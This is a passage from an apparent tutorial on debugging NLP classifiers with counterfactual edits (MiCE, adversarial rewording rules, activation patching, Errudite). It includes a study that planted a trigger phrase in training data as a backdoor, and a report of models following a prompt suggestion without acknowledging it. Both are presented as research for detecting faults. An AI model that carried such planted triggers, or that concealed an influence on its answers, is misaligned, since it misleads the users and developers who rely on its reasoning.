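Reduction shows which parts of the edit are needed to change the predictor's answer, but the developer still has to decide whether the predictor was wrong to respond to them. That depends on whether the edit also changed the right answer. The next table covers cases where the original answer was wrong and the task has two possible labels.

| | The predictor's answer stays the same | The predictor's answer changes |
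|---|---|---|
| **The right answer stays the same** | Still wrong. The error survives this change. | Now right. The original answer depended on wording that should not have decided it. |
| **The right answer changes** | Now right, but only because the text has changed to fit the answer. The predictor may have ignored the change. | Wrong again. The edit is contrastive but has not corrected the error. |

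The edit "Dreaded … never yawned" keeps the invented review favourable, and the classifier still calls it negative. "Awaited … laughed" is the useful case, because the review stays favourable and the classifier's answer becomes right. "Dreaded … yawned" makes "negative" the right answer, so the classifier's accuracy would improve even though its behaviour has not changed. The right answer and the classifier's answer would both change if the classifier called "I awaited this film for weeks and then slept from start to finish" positive. The developer would then have the requested label, but it would be wrong for the edited review.

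When a task has more than two labels, an edit may also change the right answer to a third label that the predictor misses. The developer should therefore record the right answer and the predictor's answer for each edited text, not just whether they changed.

MiCE's aeroplane edit doesn't change the right answer, since Mark still flew once. But it also makes the question easier, because the new ending has no number that conflicts with the rest of the story. The corrected answer therefore shows only that the predictor can answer the question when there is no joke to understand.

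A person should decide whether an edit has changed the right answer, preferably without seeing the predictor's answer. Automatic checks make mistakes in judging this. In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, described below, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) used a translation-based score to select rewording rules that should preserve meaning. When 26 people with training in machine learning or language processing reviewed 20 of these rules for questions about images, they accepted fewer than nine on average. One rejected rule turned "What is on the background?" into "What is the background?"

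### Oversensitivity and insensitivity

A predictor is *oversensitive* if its answer changes when the wording changes but the right answer does not. It is *insensitive* if its answer stays the same when a change in wording changes the right answer. The same predictor can have both faults.

Ribeiro and colleagues measured oversensitivity in a model that answers questions about a paragraph. They paraphrased questions by translating them into other languages and back, looked for paraphrases that changed the model's answer, and turned the differences into search-and-replace rules. They then applied each rule to questions the model had answered correctly. Contracting "is" after words such as "what" and "who" made 70 right answers wrong, or about 1%. Doubling the question mark made 202 wrong, or 3%. For example, the model gave the length of the Rhine as 1,230 km when the question ended in one question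 mark and as "more than 1,050,000" when it ended in two.

In a separate test on film reviews, replacing "movie" with "film" changed 2% of a sentiment classifier's correct answers to wrong ones. So the developer in the invented case was right to test the change from "film" to "movie" instead of assuming it was harmless.

Newer models have the same fault. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, changed the names or the way numbers were written in 677 school mathematics problems. Across the three small language models they tested, between 28.8% and 45.1% of the answers changed. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that typos and spacing changes lowered the accuracy of even the largest models it tested by several points, and that GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, had the largest drops. The examples in *perturber* (2026) include science questions where doubled spaces alone turned a right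 answer wrong.

Insensitivity is harder to notice, because the model's answer doesn't change when the developer makes the edit. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, tested for it with 50 programming problems and six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They swapped a decisive word, such as "max" for "min", asked for a program and ran it on the tests for the *original* problem. The programs passed 46% of the time, which meant they had solved the original problem, so at most 54% reflected the new wording.

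That 54% is a rough estimate. Each problem went through up to ten successive swaps, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of a single word. Some programs must have failed for ordinary reasons, since the models failed about 8% to 15% of the problems before any edit. The function to be written also kept its original name, which could contradict the edited text. When Ismailov and Asanova replaced the name with a neutral one, the share of programs that solved the old task fell to 34%, so some of the apparent insensitivity came from the conflict between the name and the edited text.

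Training data can lead a model to ignore expressions that change a sentence's meaning. *Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading* (2020) examined 647 reading questions with a potentially meaning-changing expression near the answer. The expression changed the right answer in only one of them, so a model trained on such questions can ignore these expressions with almost no loss in accuracy.

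In the aeroplane error, the predictor may be oversensitive to "two trips", or insensitive to Mark's explanation that the trips were his first and his last. The developer can test for insensitivity by changing the explanation to "Yes, one before lunch and one after" and cutting the sentence that describes a single flight, so that the right answer becomes "twice". If the predictor chooses "twice" for both versions, its answer doesn't depend on Mark's explanation. To test for oversensitivity, the developer keeps the original explanation and removes only the number.

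### Writing a cause so that it can fail

"The predictor handles non-literal language badly" is hard to refute. Any misread joke seems to support it, and a developer can dismiss any joke that the predictor gets right as too easy. A testable version names the feature, the expected change, a control edit and the inputs it covers. A *control edit* is a comparable change that should not matter if the suspected cause is the real one. For the aeroplane error, the four parts could be:

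| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Feature | A character mentions a number that differs from the true count. |
| Expected change | Removing the number corrects at least half of the wrong answers. |
| Control edit | Rewording a phrase of similar length in the same sentence, while keeping the number, corrects no more than one in ten. |
| Inputs covered | RACE questions about how often something happened, where the predictor chose the number that the character mentioned. |

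The developer chooses the two thresholds before running the predictor. The hypothesis fails if removing the number rarely helps, or if the control edit helps about as often. In the second case, the predictor's answers may be so unstable on these passages that almost any rewording changes them. The threshold for the control edit should be above zero, because harmless rewordings also change some answers, as Ribeiro and colleagues found.

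The control edit has to resemble the main edit in everything except the suspected feature. In Mark's sentence, the main edit could change "thank you very much for those two trips" to "thank you for those trips", and the control could change it to "thanks a lot for those two trips". Deleting a whole sentence would be a poor control because it removes far more text. Changing a word at the start of the passage would also be a poor control, because any change near the end may affect the prediction more.

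The list of inputs matters because it determines which results count. In Ribeiro and colleagues' work, a rule that replaces "What is" with "What's" applies to every question that contains "What is", so the researchers can count how many answers change. They can also reject a rule that changes the meaning too often. For example, they discarded the general rule that replaces "What" with "Which" because it works for "What color is it?" but turns "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?"

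A hypothesis about numbers also makes different predictions from one about jokes, although both fit the original edit. Two more versions of the passage separate them:

- Keep the joke but remove the number: Mark thanks George "for my first trip and my last".
- Keep the number but remove the joke: Mark just says thank you, and an earlier sentence mentions that George had made two trips to the coast that week.

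Mark flew once in both versions. If the predictor matches "two" with "twice", it should get the version with the joke right and the version with the number wrong. If the joke is the problem, it should do the opposite. If it gets both wrong, there may be two separate causes or a general preference for "twice". If it gets both right, the error may occur only when the number and the joke appear together. The developer then has to rewrite the hypothesis before trying it on other passages.

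## How a single edit can mislead

Even after reducing an edit and writing a hypothesis that can fail, a developer has only one flip as evidence, and it is easy to read too much into it. The flip does not show that the edit gives the reason for the error, that no smaller change would work, that the predictor itself singled out the edited words, or that the edit exposes the model's inner workings or a fault in its training data. The developer can check most of these claims, however.

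### Many edits can flip one answer

Ross and colleagues compared MiCE with human editors on 76 film reviews. Both sets of edits flipped the answer, but MiCE changed only about 30% of the tokens that people changed. Changing as much text as MiCE did, but in random places, would hit at most about 18% of those tokens. The overlap is above chance, but low enough to show that many of the reviews had two quite different edits that worked.

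Both sets of edits may include changes that the predictor didn't need, so two edits can differ in most of their words and still share the one that matters. The differences therefore don't show that each review contained two separate causes. Ross and colleagues concluded only that a single input may have several informative edits. Goethals and colleagues often found several one-word explanations for the same prompt, which supports that conclusion.

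To check for alternatives, a developer can lock the words that the first edit changed and search again. Suppose the editor may no longer touch "dreaded" in the film review and writes this instead:

> I dreaded this film for weeks and then laughed **happily** from start to finish.

If the classifier answers "positive", two different edits have now changed its answer. Replacing "dreaded" suggested that this word counts too heavily. Adding "happily" suggests that "laughed" counts too little, perhaps because people also laugh at bad films. Both may be true, since the answer depends on the balance between the two words. A developer who had seen only one of the edits would probably collect the wrong training examples, or only half of the right ones. If the second search fails after as much effort as the first, the explanation based on "dreaded" is stronger, although the search may have missed an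 alternative.

Wachter and colleagues suggested that several different counterfactuals are often more informative than the single closest one. Which one is closest depends on the distance measure, so even a perfect search would not establish which edit is the reason for the model's answer.

### Edits larger than necessary

Editors are meant to make small changes, but usually nobody knows the smallest change that would work. An edit size of 0.17 may mean that the predictor's answer is hard to change, or that the search missed a smaller edit. Filandrianos, Dervakos and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactuals of Counterfactuals*, found a way to detect some of these misses without knowing the smallest edit. They feed the edited text back to the editor and have it change the predictor's answer again.

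Suppose an editor changed three words to turn "negative" into "positive". To turn the answer back into "negative", it could restore those three words, because the predictor has already called the original text negative. If the editor changes five words instead, at least two of them were unnecessary. Let e(x) be the edited version of text x and d the number of words inserted, deleted or substituted. Filandrianos and colleagues define the editor's *inconsistency* on x as

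inc(x) = max(0, d(e(e(x)), e(x)) − d(e(x), x)).

In the example, it is 5 − 3 = 2. They then feed each new text back to the editor and write inc@n for the average of the first n comparisons.

The measure ignores cases in which the second edit is smaller than the first, since these don't prove that the first was too large. A score of zero also doesn't prove that the edits are as small as possible. An editor that always changed ten words and then restored the same ten would score zero, even if changing one word would have been enough.

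Filandrianos and colleagues tested MiCE, Polyjuice and TextFooler on 500 film reviews and a set of newsgroup posts, using the predictors from the original MiCE study. TextFooler builds adversarial examples by replacing influential words with near-synonyms. Each cell below gives inc@1, inc@2 and inc@9, measured in words, then the flip rate of the first edit.

| Editor | Film reviews | Newsgroup posts |
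|---|---|---|
| MiCE | 0.86; 5.95; 4.73; 100% | 11.11; 7.97; 6.11; 87% |
| Polyjuice | 6.21; 4.65; 2.22; 87% | 0.99; 1.29; 1.21; 77% |
| TextFooler | 0.01; 0.33; 0.49; 62% | 0.04; 0.55; 0.46; 79% |

On film reviews, MiCE changed only slightly more words to restore the classifier's original answer than it had to change that answer in the first place, but it needed many more to change it a second time. Since inc@2 is the average of the two increases, the second increase alone must be about 2 × 5.95 − 0.86 ≈ 11 words. Filandrianos and colleagues suggest that MiCE leaves parts of the original review in place, and that these keep pushing the classifier towards its first answer. A small edit would then be enough to restore that answer, while changing it again would take a larger one. In one of their examples, an edited review still contained clear praise.

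Polyjuice does not use the predictor while it generates edits, and on long reviews it often flipped the answer by deleting most of the text. In its first two rounds, 83% of its edits erased more than 70% of the review. The originals averaged 204 tokens and the edited versions 29. Such edits give a developer almost no help in finding the words that led to the answer.

TextFooler looks best on this measure, but it failed to flip 38% of the film reviews at the first attempt. Its near-synonym swaps are easy to reverse, so its inconsistency stays low whether or not the swaps explain anything. MiCE's score of 11.11 on newsgroup posts may make it look worse than it is. Filandrianos and colleagues think the score is probably high because MiCE must aim at a particular topic. If the second edit aimed at a third topic instead of the original one, restoring the original words would not have reached that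 topic, so the extra words may have been needed.

A positive score is of limited use for debugging one wrong answer because it proves that the *second* edit was too large, without showing that the first contained anything unnecessary. Only undoing the changes in the first edit can show that. The score is still evidence of how well the editor finds small changes, and a poor record is a reason to distrust a long edit from that editor. The same caution applies to self-generated counterfactuals, which often change far more than the answer requires.

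### The editor's influence on the words

The edited words may not be the ones that most influence the predictor. The editor can propose only the edits its design allows, and the predictor's output determines only whether each proposal is accepted.

MiCE and TextFooler would probably edit the film review differently. MiCE fills gaps with words that its training has linked to "positive", so it might replace "dreaded" with "loved". TextFooler deletes each word in turn to measure how much the classifier's output changes. It then looks up words with a similar meaning and the same part of speech as the influential ones, without regard to the rest of the sentence, so it might replace "dreaded" with "feared". A developer who saw the first edit would conclude that the classifier responds to how the writer felt before seeing the film. The second edit would suggest that the classifier reacts unusually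 to one word. If both edits flip the answer, both observations are correct, and the difference between them comes entirely from the editors.

Filandrianos and colleagues found signs of this influence in MiCE's writing. They measured how predictable its edited reviews were to two versions of GPT-2, a general one and one with extra training on film reviews. Between the first and ninth rounds, the text became slightly less predictable to the general model but more predictable to the film-review model, whose perplexity fell from 16.5 to 14.6. MiCE's editor had also learned from film reviews, and each round apparently made the text more like a typical review. Filandrianos and colleagues compare this to *overfitting*, in which a model learns its training examples too closely. Some words in a MiCE edit may therefore appear because reviewers often use them, rather than because they have a special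 effect on the prediction.

A developer can test for this by having MiCE mask the same words again with the *original* label in front. If T5 now writes different words and the answer still flips to "positive", then removing the old words, or rewriting at all, was enough, and the new words in the first edit don't explain the flip. The developer can also run the same editor on a second classifier. If the editor proposes the same words for two classifiers that behave differently on other reviews, the editor probably explains the choice better than either classifier does. Running a second editor on the first classifier helps too, particularly if one editor deletes or replaces words by rule and the other writes freely. A word that both editors change is more likely to have caused the wrong answer than a word that only one changes.

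### Side effects of an edit

Even an edit reduced to a single word can change more than the developer intends. In "I dreaded this film … and then laughed", replacing "dreaded" with "awaited" removes a word for fear, but it also removes the contrast between the two halves of the sentence, which no longer describes a surprise. The classifier may therefore have trouble with reversals of feeling rather than with the word "dreaded". The developer can distinguish these explanations by replacing "dreaded" with "expected to hate", which keeps the contrast.

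A language model that rewrites a text introduces more side effects than a person changing one word, and some are easy to overlook. *CLEAR* (2025), a study of language models rewriting arguments, reports that the models shortened most collections of texts by about 5% to 37% on average but lengthened one by 40%. They also used longer words and changed the sentiment, making the English texts more negative. The models were asked to improve the arguments, so a request for the smallest possible change would probably have smaller side effects.

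Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show in *RATE* how such a side effect can produce a false explanation. They studied reward models, which score the answers of language models, and used GPT-4o to rewrite texts so that only one property would change. In one test, the property was whether a film review started with a vowel, which should not affect its score. One review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o's version started with "Great" and scored −5.6. GPT-4o had also corrected the typos, despite instructions to change nothing else, so someone who compared the two scores might wrongly conclude that the reward model penalises an opening vowel by two points.

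Reber and colleagues exposed the mistake with a second rewrite, in which GPT-4o changed the opening back to "It was great". This third version also scored −5.6. The second and third versions start with different letters but neither has typos, so comparing them removes the effect of the corrections. When the researchers added more typos to the reviews that started with a vowel, estimates based on a single rewrite moved further from zero, while those based on two rewrites stayed close to zero.

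The method estimates an average effect over many texts, which Reber and colleagues distinguish from searching for the smallest edit that flips one answer. Their proof that it works assumes that the rewriter makes the same kinds of unwanted change in both directions and that these changes add to the score without interacting with the property under study. Text classifiers can easily violate the second assumption, since a typo in "dreaded" may change the score far more than a typo in "weeks".

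The idea is still useful for a single case. Suppose a language model has replaced "dreaded" in a badly typed version of the review and also corrected the spelling. The developer can put "dreaded" back and keep the corrected spelling. If the classifier still answers "positive", the word change was not needed to get that answer. When the side effects are changes to separate words, undoing them one by one works just as well. A second rewrite is more helpful when the first has changed something throughout the text, such as the tone or the length of every sentence.

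Automatic filters can catch some side effects earlier. *VoirDire* (2026) describes a study of rewritten texts in which the rewriting prompt requires every fact, number, name and claim to be kept. The researchers also limit length and how many words the two versions share, and accept only pairs that meet their conditions. People still have to judge whether the meaning has stayed the same, and they do not always agree. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), annotators agreed that rewriting seldom changed a claim's meaning but disagreed about which claims it had changed.

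A fluency score is a weak safeguard because it averages over the whole text. Suppose a language model's average error per token on a 230-token review is 2.0, and an edit introduces one bizarre word with an error of 12. If the other errors stay the same, the new average is (229 × 2 + 12) / 230 ≈ 2.04, and the fluency ratio is 1.02. In a thirteen-word review, the ratio would be about 1.38, still below the limit of 1.5 that Gilo and Markovitch used.

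An edit can also score well because of a side effect, such as correcting typos or replacing an unusual phrase with a common one, which makes the text more predictable. On the 76 reviews from the contrast set, Ross and colleagues measured an average ratio of 1.01 for the human edits and 0.949 for MiCE, so MiCE's versions were on average easier for the language model to predict than the originals. A developer who rejects only high ratios would miss this effect. Length, topic and tone can change without affecting the ratio, and the language model that calculates it has usually been trained on different text from the predictor. When Filandrianos and colleagues used two versions of GPT-2, the results conflicted on whether MiCE's writing was becoming more or less natural.

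### From behaviour to mechanism

Suppose the developer has ruled out all these problems, and "dreaded" does cause the error in this review. At least three kinds of classifier would behave this way. One adds up a weight for every word, and "dreaded" outweighs "laughed". Another relies mostly on the first emotional word. A third detects that the writer's feelings changed but uses the earlier feeling as the verdict. All three label the original review "negative" and the edited one "positive", so this pair of labels cannot distinguish them.

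Several training histories could explain the pair equally well. "Dreaded" may have appeared mainly in unfavourable reviews, or in a few favourable ones with the wrong label. The classifier may also have inherited the association from a language model that learned it from other text before being trained on reviews. To blame the training data, a developer has to look for the word there and, ideally, retrain the classifier without the suspected examples. A developer can't do this for a hosted language model whose training data is secret.

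Developers who have access to a model's internal values can test ideas about mechanism with *activation patching*. An activation is a list of numbers that one part of the network calculates for a token and passes on to later parts. For a contrastive edit, the procedure is:

1. Run the predictor on the edited text, where it answers correctly, and save its activations.
2. Run it on the original text, where it answers wrongly.
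3. Run it on the original text again, but replace the activation at a chosen token and layer with the saved one. Let the rest of the calculation continue as usual.
4. Measure how far the output moves towards the output for the edited text.

If p is the probability of the right answer, a simple measure is

recovery = (p_patched − p_original) / (p_edited − p_original).

Suppose the probability of "positive" is 0.10 for the original review, 0.90 for the edited one and 0.50 after patching. Recovery is then 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.5.

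The developer needs a hypothesis about where the relevant information should be. Replacing the activation of "dreaded" before the first layer is the same as changing the word to "awaited", so it fully restores the right answer but teaches the developer nothing new. Patching at a later layer is more useful, because the network may have passed the information to other tokens by then. If patching "dreaded" at that layer has no effect but patching "finish" restores the right answer, the information has moved to "finish".

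*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) treats a restored answer as causal evidence that the patched activation carries information the model needs. But a restored answer shows only that the replacement was sufficient in that run. To test whether the activation was also necessary, the developer can patch in the opposite direction, from the original text into the edited one, and see whether the error returns. The result also depends on the choice of edit. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) notes that in activation patching the altered prompt "essentially defines the task". Patching between "dreaded" and "awaited" traces the difference between those words, so patching between "laughed" and "laughed happily" may lead to another part of the network.

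A single edit can reveal only part of why a model answers wrongly. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) gave two small language models descriptions of moral conflicts and asked whether the writer of each was in the wrong. In half of the prompts, they added a suggestion: "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think." The suggestion lowered the accuracy of Gemma-4-E4B-it from 76.2% to 72.6% and that of a small DeepSeek model from 72.3% to 62.5%. The models often didn't mention the suggestion. A keyword search and manual check of 500 responses from each model found only 4 clear acknowledgements by Gemma and 113 by DeepSeek.

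Gemma and DeepSeek both reason at length, and two runs of the same prompt can produce quite different text. Im and colleagues therefore kept a written response fixed and compared the probabilities that the model gave each next token with and without the suggestion. A preliminary analysis suggested that the influence might pass through the wording of the question itself and through "filler" tokens such as line breaks and punctuation. They tested this by patching the activations at those tokens. Patching both groups removed 16.2% of the difference in probabilities for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek. Patching the suspected tokens had 2.3 to 8.1 times the effect of patching the same number of random tokens.

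The hypothesis did much better than chance, and reading the prompts would not have suggested that line breaks carry some of the influence. But more than 80% of the difference remained. Im and colleagues call the influence of these tokens substantial, and they acknowledge that they studied one setting and one kind of change. The percentages also measure shifts in wording throughout the response, not how many wrong final answers the patch would correct.

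### Hidden assumptions and unstable edits

The best-known critique of counterfactual explanations concerns loans. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that advice such as "you would have qualified with $5,000 more income" relies on four assumptions:

- Changing a feature corresponds to something the applicant can actually do.
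- The training data alone can provide a common scale for different features.
- The applicant can consider this decision separately from the rest of their life.
- The model is stable over time, has only two outcomes, and responds *monotonically*, so that more change in the recommended direction never makes the result worse.

A developer can freely change any word, so the advice doesn't have to be practical in anyone's life. Other parts of the critique also apply to text. In one example, an applicant raises their income by changing jobs, but this shortens their length of employment, which also affects the decision. Features that a counterfactual holds fixed may therefore change in reality. Words interact in a similar way, as the lost contrast in the film review shows.

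The problem of scale also applies to text edits. One lender's data may make $5,000 of income equivalent to a year of employment, while another's makes it $10,000, so the two lenders can give the same applicant different explanations. Measuring an edit by the number of words changed is just as arbitrary, since it gives every changed word the same weight. A model's response may also not be monotonic. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that favours applicants with two to four years in their job but not those with five or more. A text classifier might likewise respond positively to one "wonderful" but treat four in a row as sarcasm.

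A small change to the input can also change the counterfactual sharply. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) studied methods that start at the original input and improve it in small steps. Such a search can settle on a nearby solution and miss a better one elsewhere, and a slightly different starting point can change the result. They trained models to exploit this weakness. In one case, the counterfactuals for men and women who had been refused a loan looked equally demanding, but when the men's ages changed by half a year, the search found much easier routes to approval for the men. Across data on loans and violent crime, the small change made the counterfactuals 2 to 20 times less demanding for the favoured group, without making the models less accurate.

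Slack and colleagues built these models to mislead, so their results show how bad the problem can become, not how common it is. They also worked with tables of numbers, where a search can change a value by half a year. Text can't be changed as smoothly, but MiCE's search also proceeds in stages and is partly random, so there is reason to expect some instability.

*Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) defines *local instability* as the average distance between the counterfactual for an input and the counterfactuals for slightly altered versions of that input. For text, a developer could replace "film" with "movie", check that the predictor's answer stays the same, and run the editor again. It is more useful to compare the words that the two edits change than the edited texts, since the two inputs already differ by a word. It also helps to run the editor more than once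 on the same text, because an editor that samples its words may produce a different edit each time. If "dreaded" changes in nine runs out of ten, it is more likely to explain the wrong answer than if each run changes something different.

Collecting several edits for each text may reduce the problem. The survey *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (2024) describes work proving that, under some assumptions, sets of explanations for similar inputs will contain similar counterfactuals, even where single explanations might differ.

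A second edit or an unstable search doesn't make a verified flip false, which answers much of this criticism. In Slack and colleagues' experiments, a counterfactual that would have earned someone a loan remained correct after the search found an easier one. The mistake was to assume the search had found the easiest route and to judge the model's fairness by it. Wachter and colleagues compare a counterfactual to a statement about what someone believes, which can be true even if the belief is false. The classifier would have called the review positive with "awaited" in place of "dreaded", whether or not dread is related to a film's quality.

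This reply works only for a narrow claim about one version of the predictor and one pair of texts. Barocas and colleagues could accept it without changing their argument, because a loan applicant wants to know what will work next time. The narrow claim can still settle some debugging questions. If a colleague says the classifier ignores how viewers felt before they saw a film, one clean edit from "dreaded" to "awaited" that flips the prediction disproves this. It takes many more reviews to show that the classifier regularly gives those feelings too much weight.

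## Testing the suspected cause on many inputs

One of the film reviews in Ross and colleagues' study praises the characters and acting in a wartime story and ends with the rating "7/10". Their classifier correctly labeled it "positive". When MiCE changed only the rating, to "4/10", the classifier labeled the review "negative" despite the praise.

The flip suggests that this classifier relies more on a rating than on the words around it. To test this, a developer has to find out how often editing the rating changes the answer, in which reviews, and whether some other small edit would also have flipped the answer.

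### Counting the words that edits change

Ross and colleagues began by counting. They took the 902 edits that had changed at most 5% of a review's words, because they were looking for simple causes. For each distinct token t, they compared three shares:

- p(t) = occurrences of t in the original reviews / all tokens in those reviews
- p_r(t) = removals of t / all removals
- p_i(t) = insertions of t / all insertions

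The *removal ratio*, p_r(t) / p(t), divides a token's share of MiCE's removals by its share of all tokens, which shows how much more often MiCE removed the token than its frequency would predict. The *insertion ratio*, p_i(t) / p(t), does the same for insertions. (The paper prints "all insertions" as the denominator of p_r(t) too, apparently by mistake.) If "4/10" makes up one token in 20,000 but one removal in 200, its removal ratio is 100. Without the division by p(t), words such as "the" might top the list just because they are common. Ross and colleagues left out tokens that occurred fewer than ten times, since a single removal of a very rare token can produce a huge ratio.

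These tokens had the highest ratios:

| Contrast label | Removed | Inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 4/10, ridiculous, horrible, 4, predictable | excellent, enjoy, amazing, entertaining, 10 |
| Negative | 10/10, 8/10, 7/10, 9, enjoyable | awful, disappointed, 1, 4, annoying |

The counts show that MiCE changed ratings unusually often, but not how often changing the rating was enough to flip the classifier's answer. This is weaker than Ross and colleagues' conclusion that the classifier may rely on the score alone when a review contains one. A small edit was also enough to flip the answer for each of the 902 reviews, so a single strong clue probably decides more of these reviews than of the other 4,098.

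The removals are better evidence than the insertions, since the inserted words also reflect what MiCE's editor had learned from labelled reviews.

A rating in a review usually reflects the reviewer's opinion, so relying on it is not always a fault. But a rating can also act as a *shortcut*, or artifact, which is a feature that correlated with the right answer in the training data but does not make that answer right. For example, a favourable review may say "I can't believe the critics gave this 4/10", and a classifier that treats 4/10 as the reviewer's own rating will misclassify the review.

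### Could the edits miss a real fault?

Nobody knows exactly what the IMDB classifier learned, so its edits can't show how reliably this kind of analysis finds a fault. Ross and colleagues therefore planted a fault in a predictor for RACE, a multiple-choice reading test. They found 11,188 training questions, out of 87,866, whose right answer appeared almost word for word in one sentence of the passage. They added "It is interesting to note that" before that sentence in enough of these questions to make up 10% of the training data. They hoped the predictor would learn to choose whichever answer was closest to the phrase.

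The altered predictor and the original both scored 84% on the test questions, so accuracy did not reveal the difference between them, but the edits did. One passage describes a strict father whose four children all went to Peking University. Asked how many of them went there, the predictor correctly chose "All". MiCE inserted "It is interesting to note that three of them got good marks", and the predictor switched to "Three", although the passage still stated that all of them had gone. Highlighting words in the original passage could not have exposed this, because the inserted phrase was not there.

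Of all MiCE's edits for this predictor, 17.2% contained "interesting to note that". Suppose a developer reads k of them, and each has the same 17.2% chance of containing the phrase, independently of the others. The chance that all k miss it is

(1 − 0.172)ᵏ = 0.828ᵏ.

This probability is 83% for one edit, 39% for five and 15% for ten. The developer needs 16 edits to bring it below 5%. These figures assume independence, which is optimistic because several RACE questions can share a passage, and edits to the same passage are likely to be similar.

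A developer may also see the phrase without suspecting it. Ross and colleagues knew what to look for, but another reader would probably take "It is interesting to note that" for ordinary padding. If a developer notices a phrase only the second time it appears, ten edits give about a 53% chance of noticing this one.

The 17.2% also lacks a comparison. If MiCE's editor was trained on the altered passages, it may have learned the phrase as typical RACE writing and inserted it whether or not the predictor responded to it. Ross and colleagues don't report how often the same editor inserted the phrase when working on the original predictor, which would show whether the insertions depended on the predictor.

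### Turning one edit into a rule

A developer who suspects a phrase or a rating needs a way to make the same change in many texts. Ribeiro and colleagues' search-and-replace rules do this. They start from a pair of texts with the same meaning but different answers, such as "What color is it?" and "Which color is it?", and proceed in five steps:

1. Find the shortest continuous stretch that differs. Here it gives the rule What → Which.
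2. Propose narrower rules that include a neighbouring word (What color → Which color) and broader ones that replace a word with its part of speech (What NOUN → Which NOUN).
3. Apply every rule to many texts and discard those that preserve the meaning less than 90% of the time, according to an automatic score.
4. Choose a small set of rules that changes as many right answers as possible. A rule earns little extra credit for a text that another rule in the set already covers.
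5. Have a person reject any rule that still changes the meaning.

If P(x′|x) is the probability that sentence x comes back as x′ after translation into another language and back, the score in step 3 is

S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′|x) / P(x|x)).

The division is necessary because when a sentence has many good paraphrases, they share the probability, so each one looks unlikely. In step 4, the program adds one rule at a time, always choosing the one that contributes most. By the program's own measure, the resulting set is at least 63% as good as the best possible one.

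Changing "What NOUN" to "Which NOUN" turned 3.9% of the right answers wrong for a model that answers questions about images, and changing "color" to "colour" turned 2.2% wrong. Four such rules together affected more than 10%. Ribeiro and colleagues could check the suspected cause of the first effect in the training data, where no question began with "Which". They attribute the second to a probable bias towards American spelling.

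The choice of rule determines what the test covers. A rule that changes only ratings of 7/10 to 4/10 applies to few reviews. Changing every rating of 7/10 or higher to 4/10 covers more reviews and still tests the same suspected cause. A rule that changes every number to 4 would also alter release dates and running times, so a flip in the model's answer could come from any of those changes.

Ribeiro and colleagues looked only at answers that were initially right. A developer who starts from a wrong answer should apply a rule to both right and wrong answers, then count how many errors it corrects and how many it creates. The count should come from texts that weren't used to choose the rule.

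### Looking at right answers too

Suppose half of a classifier's errors are on reviews that contain a rating. This is little evidence that ratings cause the errors if half of its right answers are on such reviews too.

Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) built a tool, *Errudite*, to prevent this mistake. They had reviewed ten papers that analysed a model's errors by hand, each of which examined only 50 to 200 errors, often less than 5% of the total. In Errudite, the developer defines a group of inputs with an exact query, and the program applies it to the whole dataset, including inputs the model answered correctly.

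Their main example concerns BiDAF, a model that answers a question by copying words from a passage. One question asked who created the 2005 theme for the television series *Doctor Who*. The right answer was Murray Gold, but BiDAF answered John Debney, who had arranged an earlier version. Four of the ten specialists who tried Errudite suspected that BiDAF often did this: it found the right kind of name or number and then picked the wrong one. The query found 192 such errors, 5.7% of the total. Adding the right answers changed the picture:

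| Group of questions | Answered exactly right |
|---|---|
| All questions | 68% |
| The right answer is a name, date, number or similar item | 80% |
| The passage also contains other items of the same kind | 79% |
| BiDAF's answer is of the right kind | 88% |

Each group is a subset of the one above it. Accuracy hardly drops when there are competing names, and Wu and colleagues report that the specialists who made similar groups rejected or revised their suspicion. The 88% is weaker evidence than it looks because the last condition is bound to raise the accuracy. Every right answer is of the right kind, so that condition removes only wrong answers.

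Grouping the 192 errors can't show what caused them, so Wu and colleagues also replaced each wrong answer in the passage with the symbol "#" and ran BiDAF again. BiDAF gave the right answer in 91 cases (47%), a different wrong answer in 56 (29%), and the same stretch of text, now containing the symbol, in 45 (23%). The new wrong answers were almost always another item of the same kind.

Wu and colleagues take the 91 corrections as evidence that the competing name caused the error. That may be too generous, because the edit removes BiDAF's original answer from the text. BiDAF must then give a different answer, which will sometimes be right whatever caused the original error. Replacing the wrong name with a different name of the same kind would be a fairer test. If BiDAF also gave the new name as its answer, the error would come from how it selects among names, not from anything special about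 "John Debney".

Exact definitions matter even when a category sounds obvious. Wu and colleagues asked their ten specialists to recreate an earlier study's group of errors with "imprecise answer boundaries". One person included answers up to two words off at either end, which covered 22.1% of all errors. Another required a high overlap with the right answer, which covered 13.8%. The largest version covered 45.2%, yet the participants were very confident that their groups matched the original description. The category "reviews with a rating" would need the same care, since it could include or exclude "four stars", "B+" or a score the reviewer quotes from someone else.

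### Patterns in the data that the model ignores

A pattern in the training data may have no effect on the model, even if it has been measured exactly. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested for this in *UNMASK* using MNLI, an entailment dataset like SNLI. In MNLI, the odds of the label "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present. A classifier trained on MNLI could exploit this pattern, or it could learn to use the meaning of the sentences.

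Their program, UNMASK, has a language model propose patterns and write each one as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. It keeps a pattern only if the link with a label appears in one part of the training data and again in another. It also adjusts for the number of patterns tested. GPT-4o then edits texts to remove the pattern without changing the right answer. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. For each edited text x′, the program calculates

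Δp = p(label | x′) − p(label | x),

where the label is the one that goes with the pattern. If Δp is clearly negative on average, the classifier was using the pattern.

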